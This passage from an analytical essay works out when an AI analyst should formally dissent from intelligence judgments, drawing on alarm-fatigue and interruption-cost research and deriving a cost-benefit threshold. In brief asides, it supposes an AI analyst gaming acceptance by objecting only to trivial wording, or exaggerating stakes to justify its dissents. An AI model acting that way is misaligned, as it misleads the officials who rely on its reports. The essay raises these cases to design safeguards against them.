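Readers are unlikely to correct a bad system on their own. In the intensive care study, prescribers could mark an alert as an "inaccurate warning" but did so for only 1% of their 26,501 overrides. They were usually right when they used that label for allergy alerts, yet only one of the 48 allergy records was changed during the patient's stay, so the same false alert could return. An agency would need to ask officials why they dismissed a dissent and give someone the job of fixing the cause.

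The agency could check for fatigue among its readers by applying Ray and colleagues' definition to the dissents that later proved right. It would record how often officials acted on these dissents in the first few months, then watch for a lasting fall. With the strict system's 25 correct dissents a year, a drop from 80% to 60% would mean that officials acted on 15 instead of 20. A difference that small could easily be chance, so if a system rarely dissents, the agency might need several years of data to tell whether readers are becoming fatigued.

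## Air-traffic and tornado warnings: when false alarms lose an audience

Air-traffic records are better evidence of whether people still notice good warnings than hospital override rates, which can't show this about doctors. Radar shows whether an aircraft changed course around the time of each alert. The records suggest that people can receive many false alarms and still respond to the true ones. Researchers call the opposite result the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond to a true alarm more slowly, or not at all, after many false ones. Laboratory experiments often produce it, but studies of tornado warnings disagree about whether it happens in ordinary life.

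### Conflict alerts in air-traffic control

Air-traffic controllers have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. When software predicts that two aircraft are about to get closer than that, it gives the controller a conflict alert. Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined radar tracks surrounding 497 of these alerts at five US facilities in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), and found that 47% were false. They treated a change in an aircraft's path as the controller's response, measured when it happened, and checked whether the aircraft came closer than the minimum distance.

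Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones or take longer to respond, and aircraft there did not get too close more often. This suggests that false alerts had not numbed the controllers.

The likely reason is that controllers were already watching the same aircraft on their own screens. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert arrived. A false alert therefore took little more than a glance to check, and a controller who had tuned out the alerts would probably have spotted a real conflict anyway. This also weakens the result, because a controller who ignored every alert and watched the radar would have looked responsive in this study. Five facilities are too few to show a trend reliably.

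The share of false alerts depends on how researchers define them. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances. The estimates relied partly on how often controllers responded, so a good alert could be counted as a nuisance because a controller tired of false alarms ignored it. To avoid the same problem, an agency scoring an AI analyst should decide whether a dissent was right without looking at how officials reacted to it.

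*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports that 313 of the 315 short-term conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace were false. Two true alerts are too few to show whether controllers had stopped responding. According to the study, controllers may also start to disregard other alarms that sound the same as the false conflict alerts.

### Acting on warnings and relying on silence

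A warning system can help people in two ways. They can act when it warns them, which researchers call compliance, and turn to other work when it doesn't, which researchers call reliance. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge for readings outside a safe range. The range kept changing, so students had to do mental arithmetic to spot a failure. Each student completed 80 scored trials, half with a failure. One group had no alarm, and the other three had a computer voice that announced failures with varying accuracy.

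| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds |

The alarm prone to false alarms had a precision of 56%, compared with 30% for the lenient AI system, but students who used it were still slower and less accurate at detecting failures than students with no alarm. They responded to 93% of its true alarms, so the delay probably came from double-checking the gauge. They also accepted about a third of its false alarms as real.

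False alarms also reduced reliance. The alarm that produced them never missed a failure, and the researchers had told students which kind of error to expect, so students could safely ignore the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But their joystick work suffered during the silences, which suggests they kept checking the gauge anyway. Misses reduced reliance but did not slow students' responses when the alarm sounded.

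Dixon and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss, so they conclude that the whole system is error-prone. They also suggest that frequent alarms are disruptive simply because they grab attention. The experiment compared equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and a missed failure in the laboratory harmed nobody, so it does not show that false alarms are always worse. An intelligence agency might accept 32 false dissents to avoid one missed invasion.

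With an AI analyst, reliance would mean spending less time checking the judgments from which it did not dissent. In the earlier example, 5% of all judgments were wrong. Among those that drew no dissent, only about 1.2% were wrong with the lenient system and 2.6% with the strict one. The lenient system's silence is therefore better evidence that a judgment is right. But officials annoyed by its 95 false dissents might stop trusting its silence as well, and lose the time it could have saved them.

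People may also save time by ignoring a bad alarm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a task similar to flying while an alert system watched for other aircraft. As the system gave more false alerts, the pilots complied with it less and did better at the flying task. Officials who stopped reading an AI analyst's dissents might similarly get more other work done, so their agency might not notice that anything was wrong.

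### Readers who match their response to precision

Many people respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of subjects did this, and roughly 10% responded to all the alarms or none.

With this habit, officials would notice about six fewer errors using the lenient AI system than using the strict one, even though the lenient system finds 15 more. Suppose they study a share of each system's dissents equal to its precision, chosen at random. They would study 30% of the lenient system's dissents and notice about 12 of the 40 errors it found. They would study about 72% of the strict system's dissents and notice 18 of the 25 errors it found.

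Matching is usually a poor strategy. If a 30% chance of a serious error justifies an hour's study, officials should study every dissent with that chance; otherwise, they should study none of them. Matching makes more sense when readers can tell which alarms are likely to be true. Officials could partly judge this from a dissent's first paragraph, so the calculation probably overstates the damage. Still, it suggests that even a modest gain in precision could help a lot.

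That gain may be hard to get when errors are rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings.

### What tornado warnings do to the public

The US National Weather Service issues warnings for about 70% of confirmed tornadoes (its hit rate), and about 25% of its tornado warnings are correct (its precision). These figures are close to the lenient AI system's 80% and 30%. Weather researchers usually report the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false, which is about 75% here.

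The best-known evidence for a cry-wolf effect is Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They compared false-alarm ratios in different parts of the country with tornado casualties from 1986 onwards. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with higher ratios, even after they allowed for how often tornadoes struck, how strong they were and how much warning people had.

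This is valuable because warnings exist to prevent deaths and injuries. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether the victims had heard a warning or ignored it. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways their model did not capture.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done during 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, completing 804 telephone interviews, each within about a month of the event. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. By the study's estimates, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

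People did not seem to know how many false alarms they had received. Nearly two-thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. The actual ratio predicted what people did, but their perception of it did not. False alarms may affect people even if they don't keep count, or something else about those counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their finding, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

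A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people online across 12 southeastern states in 2016. On average, participants estimated that 39% of tornado warnings were false, but the actual average for their counties was about 87%. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

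Lim and colleagues asked people how false alarms affected them, and 58% agreed that they became more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. About 44% said they became more critical of warnings, and 38% said they would second-guess them. Many evidently had both kinds of reaction. Participants also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. But these answers describe how people expect to behave, and people often behave worse than they expect.

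### Why the tornado studies disagree

The studies measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Trainor and colleagues asked about a warning in the previous few weeks, and Lim and colleagues asked people to recall a past tornado. Memories of an older event are less reliable, so people may fail to report a warning they ignored.

Trainor and colleagues also chose counties across the country where a tornado had probably just struck, while Lim and colleagues studied a region where nearly all warnings were false. If trust stops falling once 70% of warnings are false, a rise to 90% may make little difference. The county figures in the southeastern study were unstable, because counties averaged only about 13 warnings over five years. Such random variation tends to hide a real effect.

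Sample size alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The southeastern estimates appear precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the telephone survey's, if the two sets of county ratios are comparable.

Other research is just as divided. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Ripberger and colleagues in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond to future warnings. They also cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which reducing false alarms did not significantly affect compliance with winter weather warnings. A high false-alarm ratio probably causes some deaths, since the casualty figures and the survey of recent behaviour agree, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

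Forecasters have acted on the possibility anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they raised their threshold for issuing warnings, although their skill had not improved. They now give fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit despite those risks.

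### Warnings that state a likelihood

An ordinary alarm either sounds or stays silent, so its designer decides how much risk should trigger it. A likelihood display, which Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz wrote about in 1988, tells people how probable the danger is, for example by giving separate signals for "possible" and "likely". Roulston and Smith made a similar case for weather forecasts in 2004, arguing that a yes-or-no forecast assumes a certain tolerance for false alarms, while a probability lets people apply their own.

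This would suit formal dissent because some officials have more to lose than others. A desk officer might ignore a 20% chance that a judgment is wrong, while a commander with troops near the border might want to hear about it. The lenient AI system could label its dissents as strong or weak, with the strong ones being the 35 or so that the strict system would also have sent, and the weak ones being the other 100. Officials could then read all the strong dissents and look at the weak ones only when the subject was important enough.

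Weak warnings can still interfere with other work when they are labeled, however. In a dissertation on cockpit alerts, Colcombe compared two-stage alerts with more informative three-stage ones. A lower threshold produced more false alarms, and people did worse at their other tasks. The more informative alerts did not lessen this effect. Sounds were especially disruptive because they drew attention to the alert and away from everything else.

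A memo is very different from a cockpit alarm, but officials still have to open a weak dissent to learn that it is weak. An agency could get most of the benefit by sending officials only the strong dissents and putting the rest in a list they can consult when they choose. The listed items would be logged disagreements, not formal dissents.

### When people forgive a false alarm

None of these studies separately tested the possible reasons people tolerate false alarms, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The clearest difference between the controllers and the students in the laboratory is how hard it was to check an alarm. Controllers could look at a radar screen they were already watching, while the students had to do arithmetic. A policymaker would find a dissent harder to check than either group found an alarm, because checking could mean asking analysts to reopen the evidence, which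 might take days, and the policymaker may not be allowed to see all of it.

The system could take on part of that burden by giving specific reasons when it dissents. For example, it could point out that a judgment relies on one source, whose last three reports were wrong, and an official could ask about that in a five-minute conversation. An official who is told only that the judgment is overconfident wouldn't know where to start. The system might therefore need a higher threshold for registering an objection when it is hard to check.

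It should be easier to give reasons in a dissent than with a siren, since a dissent is a written argument. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, and 35% described a warning without just cause. Some in the second group thought that forecasters had lied to them. The definition people gave did not predict whether they took protective action, though it seems natural that they would forgive a reasonable warning more readily.

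People may also forgive an error more easily if they can see how it happened. Someone who watches a storm pass a few miles to the north can understand why the siren went off. But Trainor and colleagues note that the Weather Service has no official way of telling the public that a warning was false or why, which may be one reason people's estimates are so poor.

Policymakers would know even less about an AI analyst's record. A dissent from a judgment about a rival's nuclear plans might not be proved right or wrong for ten years, by which time most of its readers would have left. This could protect the system in the short term, because readers wouldn't get angry about false alarms they didn't know were false. But correct dissents would earn it no credit either. Officials would have to judge it by other things, such as how many dissents it sends and whether they like its conclusions. They might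 stop reading a system that dissents readily before anyone knew how often its dissents were right. They might also keep reading an unreliable system because it told them what they wanted to hear.

The agency could reduce this problem by sending readers a short notice whenever events settle a disputed judgment, saying who was right and, if the system was wrong, what misled it. The notices would be worthless unless they included the embarrassing cases. Judgments that events settle within months would give readers a track record much sooner, though success on those would be weak evidence about forecasts ten years ahead.

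Severe stakes make people more forgiving of false alarms only if acting on the warning causes little disruption. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes a family part of an evening, and people are glad when the tornado doesn't come. Israel's mobilisation in the spring of 1973 was a much more expensive precaution. An official who abandons a negotiation because of a mistaken dissent will probably feel misled, however terrible the danger would have been, but might readily forgive one that only led to an extra satellite pass or a week's delay. An analyst who dissents on a high-stakes subject should therefore propose the least disruptive precaution that would make a real difference.

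## Software that weighs the cost of interrupting: deriving a threshold for dissent

Since the 1990s, software designers have built programs that work out whether a message is worth interrupting someone for. These programs usually estimate how much the interruption would help and how much attention it would take, and interrupt only if the benefit is larger. The same comparison gives a threshold for an AI analyst's formal dissents. By that threshold, an analyst that dissented whenever it was confident would often choose the wrong judgments to dissent from.

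### Interrupting someone who is reading email

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz assigned values to acting and to doing nothing, both when the user wanted help and when the user didn't. Those four values determine the probability above which acting has the higher expected value.

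The threshold rises when the user is concentrating, because an unwanted calendar window is more annoying then. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm.

LookOut could also ask the user first. A needless question is less annoying than a needless calendar window, but a question is also less useful to someone who wants the calendar. LookOut therefore had two thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and opened the calendar above the higher one.

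In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, also from 1999, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel added the losses caused by delay. People check their email eventually, so an alert prevents only the losses that would build up before they next looked. By this reasoning, a dissent is worth little if the official would learn of the error anyway before making a decision.

Horvitz and colleagues also considered combining several messages into one alert to interrupt the user only once. They warned that related messages may overlap, which makes the alert less valuable than the separate messages' values added together. An AI analyst with five objections to one estimate should probably combine them too, since the reader then has to recall the subject only once.

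There is little evidence that any of this helped users, and neither paper reports whether they got more done. One of the program's designers scored 200 emails by urgency, and the scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the program's. That is impressive, but it shows only that the program could recognise what that designer considered urgent.

### Hiding suggestions from programmers

GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, suggests code when a programmer pauses. Checking a suggestion takes time even if the programmer rejects it. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed showing a suggestion only if it would reduce the expected time to finish the code.

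They could not apply this rule directly, because their best model explained only 13% of the variation in how long programmers took to check suggestions. Instead they predicted whether the programmer would accept each suggestion, and hid those least likely to be accepted. They tested this on records of about 169,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers. One setting would have hidden 25% of the suggestions, of which programmers had rejected about 95%. A more aggressive setting would have hidden 53%, of which programmers had rejected 91%.

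Programmers accepted only 22.5% of suggestions in the test data, so the first setting would have hidden about 6% of the accepted suggestions and the second about 20%. Nobody used the filter during the study, so the study can't show whether it would have helped programmers finish sooner.

Mozannar and colleagues also found a danger in using acceptance as the goal. They cut off correct solutions to 164 programming problems at every possible length and had a model predict which version a programmer would be most likely to accept. When the programmer had already written the first line or more, the model often ranked a tiny fragment highest. In at least 40 problems, the top-ranked version was just the first word or symbol. Fragments are easy to accept because they contain little that could be wrong.

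An AI analyst trained to get its dissents accepted might develop the same habit. It would object to wording that officials don't mind changing, but not to the assumptions they hold most firmly.

### Advice that arrives a third of the time

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) ran an experiment closer to formal dissent, because their software compared its own estimate with a person's before determining whether to offer advice. They recruited 1,096 people online and asked each to estimate, for each of 50 criminal defendants, the risk that the defendant would break the terms of release before trial. Participants gave their own estimate first. Depending on their group, they then always, sometimes or never saw an algorithm's estimate, and could revise their answer.

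| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Advice they followed exactly | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.719 |
| Always | 30.5% | 0.770 |
| At random | 68.3% | 0.755 |
| When software predicted it would help | 73.5% | 0.781 |
| Only when it was actually more accurate | 72.3% | 0.825 |

The accuracy score is one minus the squared error, so higher is better. Participants in the random group and the group with the predictive software saw advice about a third of the time.

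When people received advice less often, they were more than twice as likely to follow it, even when its timing was random. But people who received advice at random times were less accurate than those who always received it. If an agency arbitrarily cut some of an AI analyst's dissents, officials might accept a larger share of the rest but still make worse judgments.

Within the random group, participants who happened to receive more advice tended to follow it less, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. The correlation was modest, at −0.23. They caution that other differences between the groups may explain part of the much larger gap in the table. The participants were also online workers in a single session, and their answers didn't affect anyone's career or any policy.

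Selective advice had one drawback that the average score doesn't show. People who received it rated 51% of the defendants who went on to break their terms as low risk, compared with 42% in the group that always got advice. But they also wrongly rated far fewer of the other defendants as high risk. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other, which the accuracy score doesn't take into account.

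### Assistants that choose when to speak

Language models have made the question more pressing, because an assistant can now produce a relevant comment at almost any moment. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise assistants that ask for help whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, because this ignores how much each decision matters. Their assistant asks the user a question only if the expected gain from the answer exceeds the effort of giving it. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with the largest gains where questions took more effort to answer.

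*ProACT* (2026) sets a stricter condition for group conversations. Its assistant can stay silent at any turn and should speak only if there is evidence that the group's work is breaking down. Under an equivalent rule, an AI analyst would register disagreement only if it found a specific flaw in the judgment, such as a contrary report that the drafters ignored.

However, models often speak too early. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked people in 35 group chats to write messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed, and to mark when they would have welcomed each one. Fifteen models then followed the chats turn by turn and chose when to post the messages. About 46% of their choices came before anyone in the group wanted the message, and only 1% came too late. The timing is also hard for human outsiders, who were early about 40% of the time on the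 same task.

Wang and colleagues found that 93% of the models' written justifications for posting cited only the message's relevance. Almost none addressed whether a later moment might be better. Each test involved a single message, so the study doesn't show how often an assistant should speak. But it suggests that a model asked whether it should dissent may instead answer whether it has a relevant objection, which it nearly always will have. An agency would do better to have the model estimate the chance of error and use a separate, fixed calculation to decide whether to send the dissent.

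People are also more receptive at some moments than at others. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day study of 15 professional programmers, found that they accepted suggestions more readily just after saving finished work than in the middle of a task. For an official, a good moment is probably when the subject next comes up, as long as no decision depends on the judgment before then.

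### The rule for dissent

*PRISM* (2026) derives a threshold for speaking from two costs, that of a false alarm and that of failing to help. The first raises the threshold and the second lowers it. Formal dissent needs a little more, because officials may ignore a dissent that is right or act on one that is wrong. Six quantities cover this:

- *q* is the probability that the agreed judgment is materially wrong
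- *r* is the chance that a dissent gets a wrong judgment corrected
- *L* is the stakes, the loss if a wrong judgment goes uncorrected
- *c* is the attention cost, the time and effort the dissent takes from its readers
- *s* is the chance that a dissent unsettles a judgment that was right
- *H* is the harm if it does

If the system stays silent, the expected loss is *qL*. If it dissents, a wrong judgment survives with probability 1 − *r*, so the expected loss from error falls to *q*(1 − *r*)*L*. But readers pay *c* whether or not the dissent is right, and there is an expected harm of (1 − *q*)*sH* from unsettling a good judgment. Dissent is worthwhile when it lowers the total, which happens when

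*qrL* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*sH*

The left side is the expected benefit of the dissent, and the right side is its expected loss. Both must be in the same unit, here hours of officials' time. Suppose a dissent takes two hours to read and check (*c* = 2), it has an even chance of correcting an error (*r* = 0.5), and a mistaken dissent does no harm beyond the wasted time (*H* = 0).

| Judgment | Chance it is wrong (*q*) | Stakes (*L*) | Expected benefit (*qrL*) | Dissent? |
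|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a trade summary | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | No |
| Date of a routine meeting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | No |
| Risk to an embassy | 0.15 | 100 | 7.5 | Yes |

Only the embassy judgment warrants a dissent, even though the system thinks it is the most likely of the three to be right. A system that dissented whenever it was more than 50% sure of an error would dissent from the other two judgments but not this one, so confidence alone is the wrong trigger. In this example, even a certain error isn't worth a formal dissent if the loss is under four hours, because a dissent takes two hours of officials' time and has an even chance of preventing the loss.

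Stakes alone would be the wrong trigger too, which was the weakness of the 1974 plan for a devil's advocate.

The harm from a mistaken dissent can change the answer. Suppose a false warning about the embassy has a one-in-ten chance of causing an evacuation that does as much damage as the uncorrected error would, so *s* = 0.1 and *H* = 100. The expected cost of dissenting is then 2 + 0.85 × 0.1 × 100, or 10.5 hours, which is more than the 7.5 it would gain. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest probability of error that justifies a dissent:

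*q* > (*c* + *sH*) / (*rL* + *sH*)

For the embassy, the threshold is 20%, compared with 4% when a mistaken dissent was harmless. If the system proposed extra guards instead of an evacuation, *H* would be much smaller, and the original 15% would probably justify dissent again.

### What each dissent costs the next one

The rule so far treats each dissent as if it were the only one. If officials received so many that they stopped paying attention and *r* fell to 0.1, the embassy dissent would gain only 1.5 hours and would no longer be worth sending, even though the danger to the embassy would be the same.

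A system can cause this without breaking the rule. Say that in a year it finds ten judgments like the embassy one, and 90 more that each have a 25% chance of a 20-hour loss. With *r* at 0.5, each of the 90 has an expected benefit of 2.5 hours and takes two, so each passes on its own. By this calculation, the ten have a net expected benefit of 55 hours and the 90 add another 45.

But if the extra 90 dissents reduce *r* to 0.4, all 100 are worth only 40 hours, less than the ten would have been worth alone. If they reduce it to 0.1, the agency loses 140 hours. The 90 dissents looked worthwhile only because the calculation left out the attention they took from the other ten.

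The remedy is to add a term for lost credibility, *k*, to the attention cost. Suppose one more dissent lowers *r* by 0.01 for each of the next 20 dissents, all as important as the embassy dissent, for which *qL* is 15. Then *k* is 0.01 × 15 × 20, or three hours. The expected benefit of a dissent must now exceed five hours, which is true of the embassy dissent but not of the 90 lesser ones.

The size of this charge is the least certain part of the calculation. Noti and Chen's scarcity effect suggests that it is above zero, as does the finding that doctors accepted fewer reminders as the number per visit rose, while the studies of tornado warnings disagree. Nobody has measured it for policymakers, so an agency would have to start with a guess and revise it as it learned how officials responded.

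The weight given to an interruption should also depend on what readers expect. The embassy dissent had a 15% chance of being right, so about 17 in 20 dissents like it will be wrong. Officials who think a dissent means "the analysts have got this wrong" would soon stop trusting a system that sent many of these. They might be more patient if each dissent stated the 15% in its first line and explained why such a small chance was worth two hours.

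### Fixed quotas and fixed thresholds

A quota is much simpler than this rule, and recent evidence supports using one. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks, with software playing customers who revealed their preferences only when asked. The researchers measured the demand on attention by counting the models' questions and adding a penalty for any that were unnecessary or hard to read.

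Limiting a model to one, two or three questions per task cut this burden by 73%, 52% and 36%. The models kept 86% to 94% of the score they had earned with unlimited questions, but they could earn much of that score without asking anything. They kept only 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that came from asking.

A hard limit controlled the number of questions better than the alternatives did. Telling the models to ask sparingly cut the attention cost by only 16%. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the rule of Dong and colleagues, which compares the value of a question with its cost, but it did not reduce the attention cost, even though Dong and colleagues had reported good results. The adaptation may have been poor, or the models may have overrated their own questions. An AI analyst that overrated its objections would likewise raise too many under a threshold, while a quota would at least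 limit their number.

The best limit on questions depended on the model. The three models that gained most from their questions did best with a limit of two or three, and the other five did best with a limit of one. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked an average of 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. An agency should therefore set any quota for dissents after seeing how good a particular system's dissents are, and reconsider the quota when it replaces the model.

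Customer service also suits a quota better than intelligence does, because one customer's request usually matters about as much as another's. The quota in the earlier example is five dissents a month. In a quiet month, two judgments deserve a dissent. In a crisis month, 20 do, each as important as the embassy one. The quota blocks 15 of them, which would have been worth 82.5 hours after subtracting the time spent reading them. If staff come to expect five dissents every month, the system will also send three poor ones in the quiet month.

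With a fixed threshold, the analyst would send two dissents in the quiet month and 20 in the crisis. This is much better, but 20 dissents take 40 hours to read, when officials are busiest. Attention is worth more in a crisis, so *c* should rise too. If each dissent displaced five hours' worth of other work instead of two, the embassy dissent would still pass, but many lesser ones would not. Some of the 20 may also stem from the same mistaken assumption, and one dissent about it could replace them.

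Limiting false dissents instead of all dissents would let a system that is usually right dissent more often, which may seem fairer, but it takes no account of how serious the missed events are. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) tested this kind of limit on warnings about financial securities, using thresholds that aimed for 0.5, 1 or 2 false alerts per security each year. The model caught 11.5%, 24.1% and 42.5% of the target events, respectively, so the tightest limit missed nearly nine in ten. The actual rates of false alerts were 0.61, 1.03 and 1.64, because a threshold chosen on one set of data rarely fits the next exactly.

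*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) offers a compromise, designed for software that warns electricity grid operators. The software has an attention budget of at most three units. Each alarm uses one unit, and the budget recovers by 1.5 units a day while the software sends no alarms. The software can therefore send up to three alarms in quick succession, but it must then wait before sending more.

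An AI analyst could have a budget that grows by five dissents a month and holds up to 15. If it used two a month in quiet times, it could enter a crisis with 15 saved and gain five more that month, enough for all 20 dissents. But it would have only five for a second month of crisis, and wars often last longer than that.

It seems best to use the threshold to choose the dissents and the budget as a safety check. When the system uses up its budget, a supervisor would look into why. The supervisor should let the dissents through if the world has become more dangerous or the analysts have become careless, but stop the model if an update has made it overconfident.

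### Three levels of disagreement

LookOut's middle option, asking before acting, also has an equivalent for dissent. The system can send a comment to the drafter, which takes less time than a formal dissent because the drafter already knows the evidence. This gives three levels. Suppose a comment takes 12 minutes, or 0.2 hours, and leads the drafter to fix 30% of real errors. Leaving out the credibility charge and the harm from mistaken objections, the levels would work like this:

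| Level | Who receives it | Attention cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged disagreement | Nobody, unless they look it up | Almost none | Whenever the system's estimate differs |
| Comment to the drafter | The drafter | 0.2 hours | *qL* is above about 0.7 |
| Formal dissent | The judgment's readers or senior officials | 2 hours | *qL* is still above 4 after the drafter replies |

The expected loss, *qL*, is 0.6 hours for the trade summary and 0.45 hours for the meeting date, so the system would only log those disagreements. A judgment with a 30% chance of a ten-hour loss has a *qL* of 3 hours, which would merit a comment but not a formal dissent. The embassy judgment has a *qL* of 15 hours, so it could merit a formal dissent.

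Even then, the comment should normally come first, just as diplomats try normal channels before the Dissent Channel. If the drafter considers the embassy objection and rejects it, the system should lower its estimate of the chance of error, because drafters fix some of the real errors it points out. With these figures, the estimate falls from 15% to about 11%. A formal dissent would still have an expected benefit of about 5.5 hours, well above its cost. If the drafter also produces good evidence, the estimate should fall further, and the system may no longer have grounds to dissent.

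In urgent cases the system should send the comment and the dissent together, because the chance of saving two hours may not justify a day's delay.

Before sending an objection, the system also needs to check whether the drafters have already dealt with it. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar step, in which a model reviewed each question before asking it. When the model had a record of the customer's earlier answers, the review removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike. For an AI analyst, the record would be the drafting file, including objections the drafters had already answered.

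### Pricing the stakes

Nobody can say how many hours the harm from a misjudged missile programme is equivalent to, but the rule often needs only a rough figure. With a 15% chance of error, the embassy dissent passes whenever the stakes exceed about 27 hours. An official who estimated them at 100 hours could be too high by a factor of three and still make the right choice. The trade summary dissent would pass only if the stakes were nearly seven hours, almost seven times the estimate. An agency could sort judgments into a few bands, each ten times as serious as the last, and examine individually only those near the threshold.

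An agency could also infer the values officials place on different errors from choices they have already made. Horvitz pointed out that designers or users who set a threshold directly imply a set of values, even if they never write them down. The agency could show officials some old judgments, tell them how likely each was to be wrong, and ask which dissents they would have wanted to receive. If they wanted one for a 10% chance of error about troop movements but not for a 60% chance about grain exports, their answers would show roughly how much more the first kind of error matters to them.

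*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), on alarms in business processes, goes further and picks the threshold that would have produced the lowest total cost on past cases. The researchers keep those cases separate from those used to train the prediction model, so that the threshold doesn't depend on how the model performs on data it has already seen. This method would suit intelligence less well, because an agency has few past wars to learn from, but it could work for judgments about elections or harvests.

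An AI analyst that rated the stakes itself could justify almost any dissent by exaggerating them, and drafters who rated them after seeing an objection could dismiss it by calling the subject minor. Officials could avoid both problems by choosing a stakes band when they commission the estimate, before anyone knows what it will say.

The attention an interruption takes is also hard to estimate. Mozannar and colleagues had detailed records of programmers at work and still could not predict how long a programmer would spend on a suggestion. They used acceptance instead because they could measure it, and an agency would be tempted to do the same.

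### Endless worst cases

If the stakes are high enough, the rule seems to justify dissent on almost no evidence. Suppose a war would do as much harm as the loss of a million hours. With *c* at two and *r* at 0.5, the system should dissent if the chance that the agencies are wrong about the war exceeds four in a million. Since nobody can rule out a chance that small, the system could dissent from every reassuring judgment on every dangerous subject.

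The variable *q* is the chance that the *judgment* is wrong, not the chance that the feared event will happen. If the agencies put the chance of an invasion at 5% and the system agrees, it has no reason to dissent, however terrible an invasion would be, because readers already know about the 5% chance. The system should dissent only if it thinks the right figure is materially different, such as 20%.

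False warnings about war can also be disastrous, because a government that wrongly expects an attack may mobilise and its rival may respond. Extreme examples usually count the catastrophe a dissent might prevent and leave out the one it might cause. Suppose a mistaken dissent has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm that is also equal to a million hours. The lowest probability that justifies a dissent then rises from four in a million to about 17%.

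That still leaves cases where an easy precaution could guard against a remote disaster. Some of these dissents are worthwhile, but the system's probabilities mean very little when they are very low. If it gave 100 judgments a 1% chance of error each and was perfectly calibrated, there would be about a 37% chance that none of them were wrong. An agency would need many hundreds of cases to tell whether "1%" meant one in a hundred or one in a thousand. A minimum probability for formal dissent, perhaps 5%, would exclude estimates that nobody can check.

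A minimum could exclude the one remote danger that was real. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) suggests a way to treat such dangers separately. Its rule for software assistants adds up benefits and subtracts drawbacks such as interruption, but it keeps a limit on severe losses outside the sum, so that ordinary benefits can't outweigh them. An agency could similarly take remote catastrophes out of the dissent calculation and have the system list them in a regular review. Officials would treat them as contingencies to plan for, without having to decide each time whether the analysts were wrong.

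### Who sets the cost of attention

Anyone who controls *c* can stop the system from dissenting. Raising *c* from two hours to eight would block the embassy dissent without anyone having to claim that the embassy was safe. An official could defend the change as a sensible response to information overload, and might believe it.

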